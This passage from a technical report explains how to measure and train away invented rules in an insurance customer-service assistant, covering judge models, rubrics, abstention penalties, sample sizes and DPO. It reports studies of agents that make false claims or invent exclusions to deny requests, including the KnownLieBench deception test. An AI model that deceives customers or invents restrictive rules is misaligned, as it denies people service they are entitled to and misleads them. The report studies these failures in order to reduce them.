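Measuring entropy catches a model that picks a period at random, but many invented rules aren't random, and low entropy shows only that the model is consistent. If most plans in the training text use 90 days, the model may answer "90 days" every time, and the invented period will get the same score as the real $40 fee. A model whose instructions push it to deny claims may repeat a false exclusion just as consistently.

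Semantic entropy is still useful where the knowledge base has gaps, because it needs no document. But it needs access to the model, so Cedar couldn't use it on old staff replies or on stored answers from a model it can no longer run.

### Checking the judge

A judge model can miss an invented rule or attribute to an assistant a claim it never made. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes safeguards against both errors in KnownLieBench, the test of customer-service agents with a motive to refuse. The judge, GPT-5.1, had to quote the agent's exact words for every false claim it flagged. A program then searched the transcript for each quotation and discarded the flag if the quotation matched nothing the agent had written.

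The quotation proves that the agent made the claim, but not that the claim is false. To determine whether claims were false, two annotators independently labelled 60 items without seeing any judge's output, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 of the items while developing the judge's instructions. The other 30 came from different test conditions, and the annotators labelled them only after the instructions were final.

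GPT-5.1 agreed with the human labels 92.8 percent of the time. Raw agreement can mislead, though. If 95 of 100 answers are clean, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95 percent of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the formula, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.815 on the two sets combined. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 61 percent, so GPT-5.1 achieved roughly four fifths of the possible improvement over chance.

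To pass, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, and no more than 15 percent of its flags could be wrong according to the human labels. Of the five candidates, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. The sets were small, with 30 items each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the first with a kappa of 0.638 but scored 1.000 on the second.

The researchers also regraded stored conversations from three models with the four other judges. The measured rates of false claims shifted by 3.4 to 6.8 percentage points on average, depending on the judge, and by as much as 20.3 points in a single case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest kappa, 0.883, but also the largest average shift. Part of the shift came from badly formatted verdicts, which the program counted as "no false claim". Good agreement on 60 items therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate on thousands of conversations. Under every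 judge, the measured rate of false claims was higher when agents were instructed to deceive than when they had only an incentive.

The bonus scheme's results depended even more on the judge. Stoianov and colleagues had four models judge the same answers from their final agent. GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5 percent, GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.7 percent and Kimi K3 1.5 percent. All four ranked the final agent above the version trained only on teacher examples. A single judge can therefore give a sound comparison between agents even when the rate it reports means little.

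Their GPT-5.5 judge had a kappa of only 0.378 against human reviewers on 1,025 answers. A manual review of the 291 disagreements found several causes:

- The judge had missed 103 substantive errors.
- Reviewers had flagged 70 answers because the labelling software had garbled the currency symbols.
- The judge had flagged 67 unsupported additions that reviewers considered harmless.
- Reviewers had overlooked 40 cases in which the agent left out required information.
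- Eleven disagreements had other causes.

After the researchers corrected the labels for the garbled symbols and the overlooked omissions, kappa rose to 0.619. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they looked for mistakes mainly where the judge and the reviewers disagreed and would not have found invented rules that both had missed. The reviewers also let 67 "harmless" additions pass, so an institution that wants to count every hallucinated rule can't use their labels.

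### Falsehoods that checklists miss

Many evaluations score an answer against a checklist, often called a rubric, of things it should contain or avoid. A checklist for the dermatologist question might have items for giving the $40 fee, mentioning the network rule and being polite. An answer that meets all three but adds an invented 90-day referral would still get full marks.

Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens in medicine. They took OpenAI o3's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error, such as a changed dose or an invented study, into a copy of each. They then scored both versions with the benchmark's checklist.

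| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Twelve clinical reviewers examined errors in a sample from HealthBench, and in 80.3 percent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

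Checklists did well when the error reversed something they covered. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 72.8 percent of pairs where the altered copy told a patient to wait instead of seeking care. Checklists did badly with changed thresholds, such as a wrong blood-pressure target, where 71.9 percent of pairs tied. Farrow and colleagues also calculated how often the original outranked the altered copy, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is chance. This rate was 0.518 for changed thresholds and 0.516 for fabricated evidence. Those two errors closely resemble an altered deadline and a citation of a nonexistent clause.

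Adding an error to the grader's checklist helps if someone can predict that error. When the checklist included an explicit item about fabricated evidence, the grader caught 90.6 percent of the invented studies, but it also flagged real ones, especially those published after its training data ended. However, nobody at Cedar could list every rule the assistant might invent.

Checking each claim doesn't require such a list. Farrow and colleagues searched the web for evidence on every claim in 380 pairs that had tied. The search-based checker picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7 percent of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5 percent of those, so it caught about 78 percent of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3 percent of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. Cedar's task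 should be easier than searching the whole medical web, because there are fewer places to look for evidence in a short plan document.

### Rules hidden in questions

An assistant can imply an invented rule without stating it. If it asks a member, "Which doctor issued your referral?", the member will conclude that a referral is necessary, but a checker that extracts claims will find none in the question.

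The hallucination judge in the bonus scheme examined only text answers, and Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the assumptions in the agent's clarifying questions or in the replies it suggested to customers. Their audit of human operators did cover questions, and the available information justified 93.2 percent of the 530 checked.

A checker can check a question by first writing out what it assumes. For example, "Which doctor issued your referral?" assumes that the member has a referral and that the visit requires one. The checker can then look for both claims in the member's records and the plan document. Without this step, training an assistant on the checker's verdicts would not discourage it from including invented rules in its questions.

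## How the error rate is scored

Once a checker has labelled the claims in an assistant's answers, Cedar can calculate the error rate as the number of errors divided by the number of claims, or as the share of answers or conversations that contain at least one error. These rates can differ widely for the same assistant.

### Claims, answers and conversations

Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's claims are invented rules and each answer contains five claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one is

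$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^5 = 0.096$$

or 9.6 percent. In a conversation with four such answers, the chance is 33 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 2 percent error rate for an assistant that gives an invented rule to a third of the members who talk to it at length.

Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer answers contain one than the rate per claim would imply if errors were independent. In Stoianov and colleagues' audit of human support replies, the checking program found full support for 75.9 percent of the claims and questions, and replies averaged a little over three of these each. If the gaps in support had been independent, about 40 percent of the replies would have had none. The actual share was 54.8 percent because the gaps were concentrated in some replies, probably including many of the longer ones. Cedar should therefore count errors per answer directly instead of calculating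 them from the rate per claim.

The error rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Stoianov and colleagues divided by text answers only, which left out conversations where the agent asked a question or handed the customer to a person. By that measure, the agent trained on filtered teacher examples hallucinated in 13.6 percent of answers and the final agent in 8.6 percent. But the first agent answered only 60.2 percent of conversations in text, compared with 88.9 percent for the final agent, so the rates across all conversations are 8.2 and 7.6 percent. The final agent is more reliable when it answers, but its customers would encounter almost as many hallucinations because it answers more often.

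Hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience* exclude the questions a model got right, so they are much higher than the share of all questions it got wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, which means it answered about 24 percent of all questions wrongly.

### Abstention and usefulness

An assistant that replies "Please call member services" to every question has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless. Cedar needs to measure separately how often its assistant abstains when the plan document contains the answer and when it doesn't. It also needs a measure of usefulness, because an answer can be fully supported by the document and still not address the member's question. Stoianov and colleagues tracked intent match for this reason. They also tracked how often each agent asked a question, handed over the conversation or left it, since doing any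 of these more often can lower an agent's hallucination rate.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They uploaded the same 1,000 web documents to each product and asked 1,000 short factual questions three times. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so a product that relied on its documents should have declined to answer those.

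| Product | Correct when it answered | Answered although the answer was missing | Abstained although the answer was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 22.2% | about 2% |
| Gemini | 97.0% | 98.1% | about 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 16.7% | about 10% |

The last column is an estimate from the published totals. The products had similar shares of correct answers, but the Gemini product almost never declined a question, while the CustomGPT.ai product declined most of the unanswerable questions and about a tenth of the answerable ones. Their prompts also differed: Do Rosario and colleagues discovered afterwards that the CustomGPT.ai product had never received the instruction, given to the other two, to decline when the documents lacked the answer. All three products ran on large models.

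### A score with a confidence threshold

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $x$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect a score of

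$$p - (1 - p)\,x$$

from answering. Cedar wants answering to pay only when $p$ is above some threshold $t$, so the expected score should be exactly 0 at $p = t$. Setting $t - (1 - t)\,x = 0$ gives

$$x = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 divided by 0.25, which is 3.

Suppose a model that hasn't seen Cedar's plan document assigns a 60 percent probability to a dermatologist visit requiring a referral. Under accuracy scoring, "yes" has an expected score of 0.6, so the model should guess. With the penalty, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. At 90 percent confidence, the expected score would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and it should answer.

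If the model has the document, a grader should mark both "yes" and "no" as wrong, because the document supports neither. Here $p$ is the probability that the document supports the answer, which should be close to 0 for a model that has read Cedar's three rules. Answering would therefore lose nearly 3 points on average.

The same rule appears in several forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses $1 - t$ points for a correct answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, which is the same scale multiplied by $1 - t$. At a threshold of $t = 0.85$, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

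The threshold expresses how bad an error is. A penalty of 3 means that one invented rule cancels out three correct answers. If Cedar worries that an invented exclusion could keep someone from treatment, it might choose a threshold of 0.9, which makes the penalty 9. Rankings can depend on this choice. In the test of commercial products, Gemini's product came first on ordinary accuracy, with 96.8 percent against 94.8 percent for OpenAI's. When Do Rosario and colleagues used a penalty of 4 and counted every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, OpenAI's came first, with an average of 0.862 points against 0.793, although the gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

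Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. Otherwise, some evaluators will prefer a cautious model and others a bold one, and only a model that is always right can score best at every threshold.

Small models make little use of this information. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 short factual questions, with the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention slightly, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the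 models the probability that their answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether they gave it.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, by estimating the model's confidence and withholding answers that fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers, but the confidence estimates have to suit the questions. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, this method did worse on another set than the simple "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.75.

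### Small and large models on a penalised benchmark

*AA-Omniscience*, Jackson and colleagues' test of factual recall, has a penalty of 1, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that abstained from every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original 2025 comparison.

Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives results for six small models on the benchmark's public questions. The table adds each model's share of wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, and the score it would get with a penalty of 3.

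| Model | Parameters | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 7.1% | 6.6% | 0.5 | −13 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 billion | 9.1% | 14.1% | −5.0 | −33 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 9.8% | 25.2% | −15.3 | −66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 billion | 13.2% | 41.2% | −28.0 | −110 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 8.8% | 41.9% | −33.2 | −117 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 billion | 15.7% | 72.8% | −57.2 | −203 |
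| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unpublished | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |

Of the six small models, Qwen3.5-4B answered the most questions correctly but had the worst score. LFM3-1.7B had the best score because it gave a clearly right or wrong answer to only about 14 percent of the questions. It scored about as well as a model that never answers, and with a penalty of 3 it would have scored worse than that model. Liquid AI, which makes LFM3-1.7B, published these results, but Artificial Analysis measured a similar hallucination rate for the model, 8 percent compared with Liquid AI's 7 percent.

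The benchmark tests recall, so Cedar can't use it to predict how often a model would invent rules when the plan document is available. It does show which models tend to guess. Scores from different versions are not comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Broader rankings have also begun to account for guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) based 10 percent of its general index of model ability on *AA-Omniscience* accuracy and another 5 percent on avoiding hallucination.

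### A test set for rules

A test set for Cedar's assistant needs several kinds of question, because a habit that helps the assistant on one kind can make it fail on another.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the document | "How many physical-therapy visits do I get?" | 20 a year |
| The answer is missing | "Do I need a referral to see a dermatologist?" | The document doesn't mention referrals |
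| Near miss, with one condition changed | "I had a routine visit outside the network. Is it covered?" | No, although an emergency visit would be |
| The institution is absent from the training text | "How many visits does Alder Health Plan cover?", with an invented document that gives 17 | 17 a year |

Near misses show whether the assistant applies a rule's conditions or just reacts to familiar words. An assistant that approves every out-of-network visit would be right about emergencies and wrong about routine care. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes how to build such cases by starting from real rules and varying the facts that decide eligibility, so that a refusal is correct in some cases and wrong in others. Annotators then checked every case against its source.

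Using invented institutions in the test documents helps show whether a model read an answer there or remembered it from training. In the test of commercial products, Gemini's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials where the documents lacked the answer, and 33 of those answers were correct. The facts were public, so the model had presumably learned them in training. A private insurer's rules are less likely to be in the training text, so answering without support from the documents would produce invented rules. An unusual limit, such as 17 visits, also makes a lucky guess unlikely.

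Cedar should report the error rate for each kind of question separately, because the overall rate depends on the mix. An assistant that answers correctly whenever the document contains the answer, but guesses whenever it doesn't, would have a 5 percent error rate if 5 percent of the questions were unanswerable and a 50 percent rate if half of them were. In the commercial test, the Gemini product answered nearly all the unanswerable questions, but this hardly affected its overall accuracy because they made up fewer than 2 percent of the total. To estimate the error rate members will experience, Cedar can weight the rate for each kind of question by how often that kind occurs in real conversations. It should also include complaints and reports of malfunctions, since Cursor's bot invented its rule in reply to such a message.

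If Cedar adjusts its assistant after every test, the assistant may gradually fit the test's particular questions, so Cedar should hold some questions back until the end. Stoianov and colleagues guarded against this by testing on 500 conversations from two weeks later, which they had not used to choose between versions. The final agent hallucinated in 7.1 percent of its answers to these, against 8.6 percent on the original test. The rate for the agent trained on teacher examples also fell, from 13.6 to 11.2 percent, so the later conversations were probably a little easier.

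### Sampling error

Suppose the assistant answers 121 test questions without inventing a rule. If its true error rate were $r$, the chance of a clean run would be $(1 - r)^{121}$. That chance is 5 percent when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/121} \approx 0.0245$$

The test therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a true rate of about 2.5 percent. If Cedar answers 10,000 questions a month, that rate would produce about 250 invented rules a month. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 error-free answers, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

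The same caution applies to the rates of zero in the KnownLieBench results, such as GPT-5.5's. Each rate is based on at most 64 conversations, so a true rate of about 4.6 percent remains possible.

Comparing two models takes even more data. An evaluation needs roughly 1,100 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 2 and 4 percent.

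Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. Do Rosario and colleagues got their 54 trials by asking the 18 unanswerable questions three times each. They estimate that the true rate for OpenAI's product is between 13 and 35 percent, a range that includes the 16.7 percent observed for CustomGPT.ai's product. That range is probably too narrow, because a product that answers an unanswerable question once is likely to answer it again.

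### Why published rates differ

OpenAI's product was wrong in 2.0 percent of the answers it gave, while the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, which could search the bonus scheme's rules, hallucinated in 68.6 percent of its text answers. Both figures can be right, even though both models had access to documents.

The tasks were very different. OpenAI's product answered short factual questions, and nearly all the answers were in its documents. Qwen had to reply to customers whose problems an older bot had failed to solve, and often had to combine general rules with the customer's records.

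The definitions of an error also differed. The judges in the commercial test compared each response with a short reference answer. They did not have the documents, so they could not check whether additional details were supported. Stoianov and colleagues' judge checked such details and also flagged broken response rules. If the Cedar assistant correctly gave the $40 fee but invented a referral requirement, it could pass the commercial test but would fail Stoianov and colleagues' test.

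Much of the remaining gap comes from differences between the models. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 17.5 percent of its answers on the bonus scheme's test, about a quarter of Qwen's rate. That is still almost nine times the 2 percent rate for OpenAI's product, which ran on the earlier GPT-5.4, so a stronger model alone doesn't account for the product's low rate.

Vectara's original hallucination leaderboard tests summarisation. Each model summarises an article, and a summary counts as hallucinated if Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores it below 0.5. The article contains everything the model needs, and no customer is asking for a missing rule, so a low rate is weak evidence of how the model would handle the referral question. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the company responded to limitations in existing detectors by introducing a judge model that uses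 human-labelled examples, and a new leaderboard that also covers question answering.

Even a single model can have very different published rates. The table lists several for the bonus scheme's final agent.

| What counted as an error | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination or broken response rule, according to GPT-5.5 | Text answers in 500 difficult past conversations | 8.6% |
| The same, according to Kimi K3 | The same answers | 1.5% |
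| Any mistake in the advice, according to experts | Live conversations | 9.3% |
| A critical mistake in the advice, according to experts | 722 segments of live conversations | 0.7% |
| An unsupported factual claim, according to experts | Answers in 800 live conversations | 0.6% |

A company could truthfully report this agent's error rate as either 9.3 percent or 0.6 percent. If Cedar is choosing between two models, it should ignore their advertised rates and test both on the same questions, with the same definition of an error and the same judge.

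## How direct preference optimisation penalises an invented rule

Cedar can also use the checks that count invented rules to train its assistant. Suppose the assistant answers the dermatologist question twice, once by giving the 90-day referral and once by admitting that the answer is not in the plan document. If a checker marks the second answer as better, Cedar has a preference pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

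Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Until then, developers usually trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores without letting it drift too far from its starting point. For any given question, the ideal solution to that problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \times \frac{e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

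The probability that the ideal model $\pi^*$ gives to an answer $y$ is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score $r$. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the equation gives the score as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Since $Z$ depends only on the question, it cancels when comparing two answers to the same question. The model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores.

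The result is a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \qquad d_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}, \qquad d_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

- $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since DPO began.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for loser).
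- $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer $y$ after reading the prompt, here the member's question together with the plan document. The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before DPO.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
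- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The product $\beta\,(d_w - d_l)$ is the margin. It measures how much more the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen, relative to the reference model, than that of the rejected answer.

### One Cedar pair

The chosen answer is "The plan document does not say." The rejected one is "Yes, a referral from your primary-care doctor, valid for 90 days." Suppose their log-probabilities change during training as follows:

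| Answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| Rejected | −25 | −35 | −10 |

(These are natural logarithms. They are very negative because they refer to one exact wording among many.)

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, as it is for every pair. Afterwards, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is

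$$0.1 \times (-2) - 0.1 \times (-10) = 0.8$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$. By this measure the model has improved a lot. Yet the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than before. The margin grew only because the rejected answer became about 22,000 times less likely.

The invented rule is also still about 1,100 times more likely than the chosen answer. It started out 3.3 million times more likely, and the DPO loss depends only on the change in this ratio. For the chosen answer to overtake it, the log-probability gap has to close by 15, which means a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20.

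Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. Both pushes have strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls from $0.5\beta$ at the start to $0.31\beta$ at a margin of 0.8. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The chosen answer can still lose probability, because the same parameters produce both answers and lowering one can also lower the other.

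A larger $\beta$ makes the pushes shrink sooner. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018, and training on this pair would nearly stop. The exact value of $\beta$ may not matter much. In the *TrueBrief* experiments, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models to summarise news, using values from 0.2 to 0.8, and the share of supported statements stayed between 63 and 65 percent.

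### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. Suppose Cedar's assistant answers the dermatologist question in four ways: a 90-day referral (50 percent of the time), a 60-day referral (30 percent), no referral needed (10 percent) and an admission that the document doesn't contain the answer (10 percent). If training eliminated the 90-day answer and the others grew in proportion, the 60-day referral would rise to 60 percent and the admission only to 20 percent. The assistant would still state an unsupported rule in 80 percent of its answers, down from 90 percent. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an answer that never appears in the pairs gets no preference signal, so the model would not learn from this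 pair that 60 days is also wrong.

The actual shift can be more uneven. When training pushes down one token, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem on this effect, in which probability moves to the output that was already most likely, even if that output was neither chosen nor rejected. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured it for *Gradient-Gated DPO* in the language model Pythia-410M, using ordinary chat data. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 on average and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

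The probability can even shift to an answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models with one to eight billion parameters on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one word showing whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model represents each word as a direction, and training moves the model along the difference between the two words' directions. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards "Yes".

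A larger experiment is closer to Cedar's problem because it concerned declining to answer. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests from Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B and trained the models to prefer refusals. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were already refusals. Training lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Cedar could make the same mistake by pairing a polite "The plan document does not say" with a curt one. Training on that pair to make the assistant more polite might make it more likely to invent a referral.

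### Keeping the chosen answer likely

A common remedy adds a term that rewards the model for the probability of the chosen answer itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. If Cedar's chosen answer has eight tokens and $\alpha$ is 1, its fall from −40 to −42 adds 0.25 to the loss, which cancels most of the 0.32 reduction from the wider margin. A model that kept the chosen answer at −40 while pushing the rejected one to −35 would now have a clearly lower loss.

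*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems. The chosen answers became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with the extra term, which also gave higher final accuracy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO with this term also beat plain DPO on a very different task.

Razin and colleagues found that the extra term prevented the collapse in refusals, but that removing pairs with overly similar answers raised the refusal rate further. They measured similarity with a score based on the model's internal representations of the two answers. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, whereas the number of differences in wording barely predicted the loss. Their filter kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, and it stopped working when they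 kept more than about 15 percent. A small insurer with a few thousand pairs might not be able to discard that many.

Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the penalty on a rejected answer once it has become unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a gate between 0 and 1, calculated from the average probability of the answer's tokens. With their default settings, if Cedar's rejected answer had 15 tokens, the gate would be 0.99 at a log-probability of −25, 0.46 at −35 and 0.04 at −50. The table compares this method with others on Pythia-410M. All figures are changes in log-probability, and the margin is the gap between chosen and rejected answers before multiplying by $\beta$.

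| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift, which weakens the push for all pairs | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO, which aims for a fixed margin | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO, which aims for fixed scores | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

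The methods with the largest margins did some of the worst damage elsewhere. Cedar should therefore track the chosen answers' log-probabilities during training as well as the margin. It should preferably do this on pairs held back from training, because *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that these log-probabilities also fall on test data. These measurements can reveal a fault in the training, but they can't confirm that the assistant has improved, because none of them shows how often a model invents things.

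*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the answer the reference model would give by default. The penalty could help if the preference pair rejects a 60-day referral but the assistant usually answers 90 days.

### Making the pairs

Cedar could get its pairs in three ways, which differ in who writes each answer.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Main weakness |
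|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One of the assistant's own answers without an invention | One of its own answers with an invention | It may produce no clean answer |
| Injecting errors | A correct answer, such as "20 visits a year" | The same answer with an error added, such as "30 visits a year" | The assistant may never make that error |
| Expert editing | An expert's correction of the assistant's answer | The assistant's original answer | The assistant may be very unlikely to write the correction |

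Sampling targets the inventions the assistant actually produces, but it depends on some of the answers being good. If the assistant admits that the document is silent only 5 percent of the time, eight samples have a 34 percent chance of including such an admission, and 32 samples have an 81 percent chance. Choosing the least bad sample is risky. If one answer invents a referral and an expiry date, and another invents only the referral, preferring the second teaches the assistant to state the invented referral.

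Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, a study of models that answer questions about images. They train a classifier to label each sampled answer as hallucinated or clean, then pair a clean chosen answer with a hallucinated rejected one. They sample again after each round of training because the model's mistakes change. They drop any question whose samples are all clean or all hallucinated, so hard questions, on which every sample contains an invention, are left out until the model improves.

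Injecting errors is easy and gives precise control over the rejected answer. But if Cedar injects "valid for 60 days" while its assistant always writes "90 days", the training penalises a mistake that the assistant wasn't going to make. Yu and colleagues argue that a model's dominant hallucination tends to stay dominant when the training answers don't come from the model itself. Crude errors are also a problem because, according to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), probability gets squeezed into unwanted outputs precisely when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that the model can already tell is bad.

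An expert's edit pairs a real mistake with a reliable correction. Expert editing costs more than the other methods, but a strong language model can do the editing instead if it has the plan document.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared systems of all three kinds, each a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that describes images. Before preference training, 34.7 percent of the model's descriptions contained a hallucination. The rate was 16.2 percent after training on sampled pairs, 32.2 and 34.3 percent in two systems with injected errors, and 35.6 percent in one with edited answers. The systems also differed in the amount and source of their data, so the method of making pairs may not explain the whole gap. Editing can work well, since one system with edited answers lowered the rate from 31.8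 to 13.4 percent in the 13-billion-parameter version.

### Answers the model would never write

Yang and colleagues argue that some edited answers give poor results because their starting probability is low. In their view, DPO can never teach a model a chosen answer that the reference model gives a probability close to zero.

Their argument starts from the aim DPO shares with reinforcement learning, to raise the score while staying close to the reference model. The penalty for moving away depends on the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. If the old probability approaches zero and the new one does not, the penalty grows without limit, so the ideal model never gives such an answer.

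Training can also stall. Suppose an expert writes a long reply with a starting log-probability of −200, and the first few steps raise it to −150. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that alone gives a margin of 5, which reduces the loss to 0.007 and the push to about one seventy-fifth of its initial strength. But at −150, the model will still never write the reply. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem because the model learns from answers it has just sampled.

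Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, had heavily revised. Plain DPO hardly changed the probability of the revised answers. Their remedy, OPA-DPO, first uses supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers and on reference answers from the dataset, then runs DPO with the fine-tuned model as the new reference model. After the fine-tuning, the revised answers are ones the model might plausibly write. The table shows the share of image descriptions that contain a hallucination.

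| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

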